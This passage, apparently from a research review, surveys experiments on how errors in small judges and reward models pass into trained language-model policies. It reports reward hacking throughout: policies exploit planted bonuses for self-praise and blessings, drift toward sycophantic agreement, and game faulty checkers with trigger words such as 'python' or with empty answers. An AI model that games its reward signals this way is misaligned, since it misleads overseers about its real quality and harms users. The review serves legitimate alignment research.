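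### Why format is easy to exaggerate

Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its format much more easily than its content. Bold type takes a few tokens, requires no knowledge and suits almost any prompt, so thousands of updates push the policy in the same direction. The changes that improve an answer about tax law have much less in common with those that improve an answer about Greek verbs.

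Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold headings over responses with two, and it came to write 81 per answer. The model itself had written both responses in each of the 16,384 pairs, following an instruction to include an exact number of headings, and a program checked the count.

Several choices made this result unusually extreme. Every prompt ended with a request for bold sections, so the model already used several before training. The labels were unanimous, so the DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. The researchers tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ and kept the setting that did best on held-out data. Their version of DPO also divides by response length and uses a $\beta$ of 5 or 10. For a 300-token response, that gives each token's log-ratio a weight of 0.017 to 0.033, compared with 0.1 in the standard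 loss at $\beta = 0.1$. The policy therefore has to move further to reach the same margin.

### Words, tone and self-praise

A bias can also enter through a live judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward from two judges. One scored each answer against a rubric. The other checked whether the answer had a chosen feature, and if so, the reward rose by 0.5. This is the additive bonus from the theory of systematic errors. It is a large one, since the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

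They tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a prescribed output format. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in separate runs on instruction-following tasks and health questions. They recorded each of the two judges' scores, so they could see when the total reward rose while the rubric score stalled or fell.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in instruction-following and the prescribed format in health answers, probably because the policy almost never produced these features there by chance. This fits the earlier point about coverage.

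The six successful cases began at very different times. To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 training steps and divided the odds that a successful answer contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful answer did. A ratio of 1 means the feature and success are unrelated.

| Feature and task | Odds ratio in early training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
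| Blessings, health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words, health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Prescribed format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the features least associated with good answers took longest to spread. A feature that often appears in good answers is reinforced along with them, but one that appears mostly in poor answers must first make up for their lower rubric scores. There were only six cases, but if the pattern holds, policies would pick up a judge's preference for length or headings early, because good answers are often long and often have headings.

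Once exploitation had begun, every feature except the prescribed format spread quickly. Raising the share of high-scoring answers with that format from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the words every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format only 66% of the time. So a small policy can struggle to produce a rigid structure, even though bold type and lists are easy to exaggerate.

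The planted bonuses also made the policies worse at their tasks. On a benchmark of health questions, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the rubric alone, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. With the bonuses for particular words and for blessings, it scored 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of the gain from the rubric. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark that another language model grades, scores often did not show this decline. The policy that had learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus.

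Both judges were copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, much larger than the policy, so the experiment shows how a policy finds a bias but not which biases a small judge would have. Wang and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B, and Zhang and colleagues trained only 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies. How policy size changes these effects is still unknown.

### Sycophancy from a rubric

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, planted a bias that a developer might introduce by accident, unlike the obviously artificial bonus for blessings. They had Claude Opus write judging rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The social harmony rubric favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

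For each of 20 qualities, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO twice, once with a rubric that emphasized the quality and once with one that emphasized its opposite. They then gave the policies 3,328 messages designed to draw out agreement and counted how often the policies endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. For these counts, they used a different grading prompt that included notes on whether each claim was valid.

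After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to value the quality agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and those trained on the opposite did so 36.9% of the time. The difference was positive for all 20 qualities and largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The average difference was still growing, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

The effect is consistent but much smaller than the effects on format. One likely reason is that the researchers drew their training prompts from ordinary chat data. Any answer can contain bold type, but a policy can practice agreeing with a mistaken user only when the user is mistaken. A policy trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, and emphasizing the quality added only about 2 percentage points. A typical rubric would probably add less, because the researchers had searched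 3,602 qualities for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### Sycophancy from answers that show none

Labels can also make a policy more sycophantic when almost none of the answers being compared are sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* followed up the rise in agreement during OLMo 3's DPO stage with an experiment on the labels, measuring how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 did this 12% of the time before DPO. Training it to prefer answers from Qwen3-32B over answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B raised the rate to 35%. Training on the same answers with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

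The larger Qwen model gives in to users about 22 times as often as the smaller one, and OLMo apparently learned this difference from answers that rarely showed it. Only 4% of the examples in the full OLMo 3 preference data had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while imitating the preferred answers raised it less than half as much as DPO.

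Model size determined these labels, without a judge. But a judge that usually prefers the stronger model's answers would produce similar labels, and in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with a similar size rule on about four in five pairs. Reversing the labels also reversed every other difference between the two models, including the difference in ability, so the experiment isolates sycophancy less cleanly than removing bold type from a response isolates bold type. It does show that a judge could pass on a habit that nobody would find by reading the preferred answers.

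### Position bias has no direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested how a judge's position bias affects the policy trained on its labels. A direct test would use a judge with a known position bias to label the same pairs twice, once in a fixed order and once in random order, then train a policy on each set of labels. In theory, random order will only weaken the training signal, while a fixed order can teach the policy the style of whichever model's responses come first.

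The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who developed Rubric-ARM, the small judge in the earlier audit whose verdicts depended least on the order of the answers. They state that randomizing this order while training the judge reduces position bias in the policy too, but they measured the bias only in the judge. Their policy training also removed most of the effect they would have needed to measure. For DPO, they kept only the pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. For online training, they had the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer in both orders and averaged the verdicts.

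The same 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 55.4 across several benchmarks when trained online with Rubric-ARM as the judge, and 52.3 with RM-R1, whose verdicts depended more on the order of the answers it compared. Rubric-ARM was also more accurate overall, so the difference is only weak evidence about the effect of position bias.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu and colleagues found that when a judge scores one answer at a time, reordering the rubric can change which answer ranks first. That could change which answer training reinforces, but they did not train a policy to test this.

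A direct test would also need pairs in which the order correlates with a difference between the answers, for example because a script sorted them by length or by an earlier score. If both answers are independent samples from the same policy, listing them in the order they were sampled has the same effect as shuffling them.

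## Experiments that compare random flips with systematic errors

Two judges can be equally accurate and still train different policies. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of a set of pairs, and each judge mislabels 20% of the pairs. One judge makes its mistakes at random, so longer answers win half of its comparisons. The other errs only by choosing the longer answer when it is worse, so longer answers win 70%. In theory, random mistakes slow learning, while mistakes that favor length teach the policy to write longer answers. Researchers test such predictions by corrupting labels or rewards at a known rate and training on the result.

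### How much flipping a reward model survives

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets with 30% of the labels flipped, and the models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy. Larger models were not reliably more robust. On UltraFeedback, models from 350 million to 7 billion parameters all kept 93–95%. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human-labeled dialogues, the 350-million-parameter model kept 89%, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept only 79%.

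Confidence falls before accuracy does because random flips shrink the gap between two answers' scores without reversing it, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. The ranking changes only if the model's estimation error exceeds the remaining gap. This happens first on close pairs, where randomly flipping 30% of the labels reduces a 60% preference to 54%.

Some of the lost confidence had been unjustified. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the models' calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions come true. But reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward gaps as well as their direction, so a reward model can do well on an accuracy test and still give the policy a weak signal.

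Public datasets also contain wrong labels before researchers flip any. If 25% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% of all labels at random, 40% end up wrong. These existing errors may be one reason DPO does poorly in some flip experiments. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that DPO's preference accuracy, which would be 50% with random guessing, fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40% of labels flipped.

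### From flipped labels to the policy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) avoided the problem of unknown starting errors by training an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. The reward model labeled the pairs. The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the policy on the resulting data with DPO. They also used the reward model to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the starting model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering in dialogues.

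When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of errors lowered the policy's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. The formula for random flips predicts a similar curve. The signal is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, so going from 10% to 20% wrong labels removes a quarter of it, while going from 40% to 45% removes half. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an upper bound on the policy's shortfall from the optimum for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it is five times as large at 40% flips as with clean labels.

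Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy beat the starting model more than half the time, but with 50% wrong it lost more often than it won. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates that 20–40% of real preference labels are wrong, and the top of that range is about where the win rate starts to fall steeply. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also found small losses at the lower error rates. On a planning task, DPO's win rate against a large PaLM 2 model was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 30% flipped, compared with 47.7% before DPO.

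Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: flips with a fixed probability, flips that were more common when two responses were close in quality, and random noise added to each response's score. All three did about the same harm at equal error rates, and they concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But all three are random errors, because the chance of a mistake depends only on how good the responses are, so the conclusion does not extend to a systematic error such as a judge's preference for long answers.

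Strengthening the KL penalty did not help and sometimes made the policy worse. This fits the theory, in which random flips already keep the policy too close to its starting point.

A systematic error can do less harm than a random one if it gives the policy nothing to exploit. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons graded from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns how large a reward gap each grade represents. With clean labels, the average score on a reward-model benchmark was 0.843. When they moved some or all of the labels by one grade, the score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. Replacing 25% of the labels with random grades did little harm, but the score fell when more were replaced. Moving a label by one grade usually leaves the same answer ahead, and the learned gaps can adjust to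 the shift. The researchers did not train a policy on these reward models.

### Wrong labels that nobody planted

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for existing wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the data in different random orders and averaged the gap between the scores the models gave the two responses in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the response labeled as worse scored higher on average. In a validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs where the scores most strongly contradicted it, compared with 96% of the 500 where they most strongly supported it.

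They then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data, sorted by how disputed the labels were. Models trained on the two most disputed tenths did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels in those tenths produced useful models. This result doesn't show that the errors were systematic, because random errors would produce it too. Sorting by disagreement groups wrong labels together, whatever caused them, and a model trained mostly on reversed labels learns reversed preferences.

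In simulated robot tasks, imperfect labels did more harm than test accuracy suggested. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) first trained a reward model for a robot arm on labels computed from the true reward. It ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it reached its target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to spin because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data.

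The researchers then tried four kinds of imperfect labels, including one with 10% of the labels flipped at random. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. By one measure, the reward models trained on imperfect labels were closer to the true reward on their training data than the model trained on error-free labels, but further from it in the situations the policies later reached. Errors that look harmless on a fixed dataset can therefore grow when a policy reaches situations outside it. Language models may be less exposed to this problem than these robots, because they are already competent when preference training begins and a KL penalty usually keeps them near familiar text.

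### Delay, plateau or collapse

Preference experiments rarely have known correct answers to measure the policy against, but math problems do. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the policy's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Unlike preference training, this method grades each answer separately and has no reward model to average over the mistakes. Researchers can train a policy with a faulty checker and track the policy's true accuracy with a perfect one.

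Egashira and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested the effect of checker errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, for up to 500 steps. In each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The researchers gave an otherwise correct checker one rule for making errors, and changed that rule between runs. After training, they measured each model's accuracy on 500 new questions.

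| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that display a formula on its own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
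| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly. The researchers sorted the outcomes into three types. In a *delay*, the policy learns more slowly but ends near the accuracy it would have reached with a perfect checker. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic rule against displayed formulas also caused only a delay, because the policy stopped displaying formulas and then learned normally.

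In a *plateau*, accuracy improves and then stops too early. A checker that accepted answers close to the truth was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing left to learn from.

In a *collapse*, the policy loses abilities it already had. With the rule for "python", Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%, and the policy solved only 4% of questions even with sixteen attempts at each. With the same number of attempts, the policy that had stalled with "Certainly" solved 90%, about as many as the one trained with a perfect checker. It could therefore still find correct answers but had not learned to give them reliably.

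The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one word stalls a policy and another ruins it

Under both word rules, the policies changed more than a single word in their answers. With "Certainly", the policy opened cheerfully and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program followed by a made-up output. It could not run the program, so the number was usually wrong.

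To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. An answer's advantage is its reward after GRPO has adjusted it for the rest of the group. The conditional advantage uses the true rewards and averages the advantages of all the answers that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect checker. In a group of four with two correct answers, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage in that group is −0.33. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

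The other quantity that matters is how often the trigger appears before training. The researchers chose 51 three-word phrases, each appearing in 5–15% of the starting model's answers, and trained a separate policy with each phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Conditional advantage | Share of answers at the start | Final true reward |
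|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases common in good answers spread along with those answers, and accuracy plateaued. The effect of phrases typical of poor answers depended on how frequent they were at the start. "Let me verify" disappeared and did no harm, but "Reason step by" took over, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

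Group size helps explain why a phrase's frequency matters so much. If the four answers to a question are independent, a phrase that appears in 5.9% of answers appears in about 22% of groups, and one that appears in 12.8% of answers appears in 42% of groups. In the other groups, training reinforces correct answers that do not contain the phrase. A rare phrase that seldom appears in correct answers can therefore disappear before the checker has mistakenly rewarded it often enough to make it common.

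The outcome can also depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. With the "Certainly" rule, its accuracy stalled below the base Qwen model's.

### Rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones

If a checker's only error is rejecting some correct answers, it never rewards a wrong one, so to earn more reward the policy has to answer correctly and avoid whatever triggers the rejections. A checker that accepts wrong answers lets the policy earn reward without answering correctly.

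Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case with a checker that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. OLMo instead repeated words until the language-detection software misclassified its answers. Wrong rejections can therefore produce strange habits even when they leave accuracy largely intact. They also do lasting harm if the policy cannot avoid them. For example, if a checker rejects every answer on some topic, the policy learns nothing about that topic from it.

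This experiment also shows that a checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to the result of training. The checker that rejected English began with one of the worst error rates in the study but caused only a delay. In another test, the researchers restricted the rule that accepted answers close to the truth, so that it accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. The restricted checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse policies, probably because it pushed them toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

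Real judges seldom make the same mistake every time, and this inconsistency can protect the policy. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, the policies no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word at all. The trick then earns an average reward of 0.5, which is less than a policy earns once it gets most of its sums right.

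Some triggers are also hard for the policy to produce. A checker that accepted any answer within a narrow range of lengths mostly delayed learning, and its rate of wrong acceptances usually stayed below 30%. A judge that prefers longer answers is easier to exploit, since the policy only has to write more.

### How far the pattern extends

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies supports the main finding that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one of the studies, a language-model judge tended to approve generic openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Another study repeated the same training with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, so chance can determine whether a policy finds a judge's weakness.

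The error rate still matters to some extent. One study found that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Models vary widely in how well they tolerate random errors. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for only 30% of questions. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

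Qwen's tolerance of random errors may come partly from what it had learned earlier. In a separate study, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model could reconstruct the rest for 55% of the benchmark, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the problems were in Qwen's training data. Training with rewards may therefore have brought out existing knowledge almost regardless of the rewards. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence that random errors do little harm depends heavily on one model family.

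Training settings also affect the results. In experiments with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty but without clipping, which limits the size of each update, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

The rule that wrong rejections are milder than wrong acceptances also has exceptions. In an experiment on writing programs with $J = 0.3$, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, a small difference in the expected direction. With a perfect checker, it scored 20.8. In the ETH Zurich experiment, random rejections hurt OLMo more than equally frequent random acceptances did. Wrong rejections that occur naturally can also do lasting harm, since repairing those of a rule-based checker raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. The asymmetry is clearest for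 systematic errors, where a policy can learn to avoid outputs that are wrongly rejected and produce more of those that are wrongly accepted.

### Errors that cluster within a prompt

Flipping the rewards of individual answers does more damage than flipping those of whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the result with correct rewards, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0–4.7 points.

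GRPO's formula suggests why. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct. Flipping the whole group gives every answer the same reward of 0, so the policy does not change. Flipping only one gives that answer a reward of 0 while the others keep a reward of 1. Dividing by the small standard deviation then gives it an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. If 10% of individual rewards flip at random, 57% of such groups penalize at least one correct answer.

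Natural errors fall between these two cases. Xin's earlier estimate that eight answers to one question are worth about 1.7 independent ones uses a correction from surveys. The correction divides the group size $k$ by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors.

The clustering depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was close to zero for answers with unit labels and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial sample from a 7-billion-parameter model had a higher overall correlation, 0.66, than the main sample, which came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Xin did not separate the effect of the answers' form from that of the questions' difficulty.

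Clustered errors, where a checker misjudges a whole group in the same way, therefore create few false contrasts, but the policy also learns little from that question. Adding different questions can make up for the loss. Errors can also cluster in preference data. If a small judge misunderstands a prompt that has several preference pairs, its mistakes on those pairs will not cancel as independent mistakes would.

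### What changes when the judge compares pairs

Small judges often compare two answers instead of passing or failing each one, so their errors no longer divide into wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. If a pass/fail checker sees one correct and one wrong answer and misjudges one of them, both get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the pair. If a judge that compares the two makes a mistake, it prefers the wrong answer, and DPO then makes that answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

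Judging answers in pairs also makes some plateaus less likely. Once every answer opens with "Certainly", a checker that accepts any answer with that opening can no longer separate good answers from bad. A pairwise judge that adds a fixed bonus for the word adds it to both answers, so the bonus cancels and the result depends on quality again. The policy would still open with "Certainly" but could keep improving. A bias toward longer answers doesn't cancel in this way, because one answer can always be longer than the other.

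The two quantities that predicted the outcome in the arithmetic experiment should also matter for pairs. A policy is more likely to pick up a judge's bias if the favored property is already common in its answers and tends to accompany good ones. In the earlier experiment with planted bonuses, the features least associated with good answers took longest to spread, which is consistent with this.

### Errors that depend on what the judge sees

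The most direct comparison in preference training comes from simulated robots. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had a program compare pairs of short movements using the true reward, then corrupted 10–40% of its labels. In some runs every label was equally likely to be corrupted, while in others the errors depended on features of the pair, such as how similar the two movements were, how much their joint forces differed or how unsure the reward model was about them.

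With 10% of labels wrong, targeted errors produced a worse policy than uniform ones in 83% of comparisons. At higher rates, the result depended on the task. With 30% wrong, a simulated cheetah scored 473 under uniform errors and 182 when the errors fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate. On a walking task, the policy scored 363 under uniform errors and 498 under targeted ones. Scores varied widely between runs. All of these policies were trained with a method designed to detect wrong labels when errors are uniform, so the differences partly reflect which errors that method could detect.

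Li and colleagues also used real AI judges. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, compared pictures of a cart balancing a pole. For each judge, they also trained a policy on labels with uniform errors at the same rate as the judge's. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Judge | Wrong labels | Score with the judge's labels | Score with uniform errors at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
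| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest judge was wrong almost half the time, but its labels still trained a usable policy, while training failed completely with uniform errors at the same rate. Most of the judge's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical pictures, where choosing the wrong one matters little, and it was usually right when one picture was clearly better. The result for the 32-billion-parameter judge contradicts this pattern, but the researchers ran the larger judges only once. On a harder task, moving a ball into a goal with a robot arm, even the largest judge mislabeled 30% of pairs, and none of the policies solved the task.

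A small judge can therefore be more useful than its accuracy suggests if its errors fall on near ties. But these errors did not consistently favor any feature that a policy could exploit. None of these experiments compares language models trained on two equally accurate sets of labels, one with random mistakes and the other with mistakes that favor longer answers.

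## Policies trained on small-judge feedback and graded by a stronger evaluator

Unlike planted errors, a real small judge's mistakes are not known in advance, so researchers look for them in the trained policy by using a second, stronger evaluator. The small judge supplies the reward for training, and the stronger evaluator, called the gold judge, only grades the policy's answers. If the small judge's scores keep rising while the gold judge's scores stall or fall, the policy is learning to write answers that the small judge overrates. The gap between the two scores then serves as a measure of the transmitted error.

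### Gold scores that rise and then fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design at OpenAI because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 90,000 of these labels, and each was then used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

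The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The researchers call this *overoptimization*. By the gold model's standard the labels contained no mistakes, so the error came from what the small models failed to learn. One formula fitted the gold scores well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $R(d)$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from that policy, and $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Larger reward models had a smaller $c$, so the gain peaks later and higher. If the formula still holds that far from the starting policy, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reward models trained on more comparisons also produced better gold scores, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far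 a policy should move for a given number of comparisons.

Random noise in the reward would not normally cause such a fall. If the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the small model's score but never drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to rules, such as a preference for longer answers, that stop working outside the reward model's training data.

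A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and it exploited the reward model about as much. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

### A 125-million-parameter judge compared with people

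Tao and Li compared a small judge's labels with human ones as training data for policies. They first trained the small judge, OPT-125M (125 million parameters), on the human labels for part of a set of about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They then trained two versions of each policy on the remaining pairs, one with the small judge's labels and one with the original human labels. A gold judge, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, graded the policies.

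Policies trained on the small judge's labels matched or beat those trained on human labels. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy had an average gold score of 4.84 with the judge's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Mistral 7B scored 7.90 and 7.19, respectively. Results were similar for larger OPT policies (up to 13 billion parameters), for two other model families, and for Reddit summaries, where the judge learned from half of the labeled data. Even when the judge had learned from only a sixteenth of the dialogue data, the policy trained on its labels was almost as good as the one trained on human labels.

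The evidence supports a match more strongly than an advantage. When Tao and Li repeated the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison with five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, and runs varied enough that chance could explain the difference. GPT-4 compared the two versions of five policies on 100 prompts and preferred each version about half the time. With so few prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

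The judge's size made little difference. Judges with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, trained the same way as OPT-125M, produced policies about as good as those from OPT-125M. GPT-4, which was only prompted to act as a judge, sometimes produced worse ones. OPT-125M had an advantage over GPT-4 here because it had learned from people's choices in the same dataset.

### Better choices or shared tastes

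The small judge agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To test whether its disagreements had the same effect as random errors, Tao and Li also reversed human labels at random until 60.6% still matched the originals. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels, and separately on the pairs where the judge agreed with the human labels and the pairs where it disagreed. Before this training, the policy's gold score was about 2.2.

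| Pairs used for training | Gold score, small judge's labels | Gold score, randomly reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs whose label matches the human one | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs whose label contradicts the human one | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The small judge's disagreements with people did much less harm than equally frequent random reversals, partly because they fell mostly on close pairs, as with the small image judge in the cart-and-pole experiment. Where the judge and people agreed, the preferred response's gold score was higher by 2.27 on average. Where they disagreed, the response people had chosen scored only 0.36 higher. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to compare each pair ten times. On pairs where the judge and people disagreed, GPT-4 made its more frequent choice 66% of the time on average, barely above the 62% that coin flips would produce.

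Tao and Li's explanation is that human labels are unreliable too. When the small judge and the human labels disagreed, the gold judge scored the small judge's choice higher in 44.3% of cases, and in a separate check GPT-4 preferred that choice 46% of the time. They describe this as the small judge doing better than people in nearly half of the cases, though it also means that people did better slightly more often. The disagreements covered 39.4% of pairs, so the small judge's labels matched the gold judge's ranking only about 4.5 percentage points less often than the human labels did. By this standard the two sets of labels were almost equally good, so it is unsurprising that they trained similar policies.

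That standard depends on the gold judge being right. In one example, a user asks which vegetables are healthiest. One response names four, and the other asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. People chose the clarifying question, but both judges preferred the list, and many readers would agree with the judges. In another example, about pacemakers, both judges preferred an explanation about twice as long as the one people chose, and it is less clear who was right.

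If the small judge and the gold judge both overrate fuller answers, the policy will learn to write them and its gold score will rise. This could help explain why, in the table, training only on pairs where the judge contradicted people raised the gold score to 4.01, even though the gold judge slightly preferred the human choice in those pairs. The policy may have learned a property that both judges reward, whether or not readers value it. Some of the gain probably also came from an earlier training stage, in which the policy imitated the preferred responses.

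Tao and Li got the same result with two other reward models as gold judges, but reward models can share biases. GPT-4 also had instructions to consider the level of detail when grading. The policies could write at most 256 tokens per answer, which limited how much they could gain by padding.

A follow-up paper, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), gives more evidence about where small judges' errors lie. The researchers trained judges with 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters and measured each judge's confidence by the difference between its scores for the two answers. They then measured how often a strong reward model scored the trained policy's answer to a test prompt above that of the same model before preference training. For a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this share averaged 66.7% with all of the 125-million-parameter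 judge's labels, 70.0% with only the most confident 30% of them, and 65.7% with human labels. For a 7-billion-parameter policy taught by the larger judge, the share rose from 60.8% to 66.9%.
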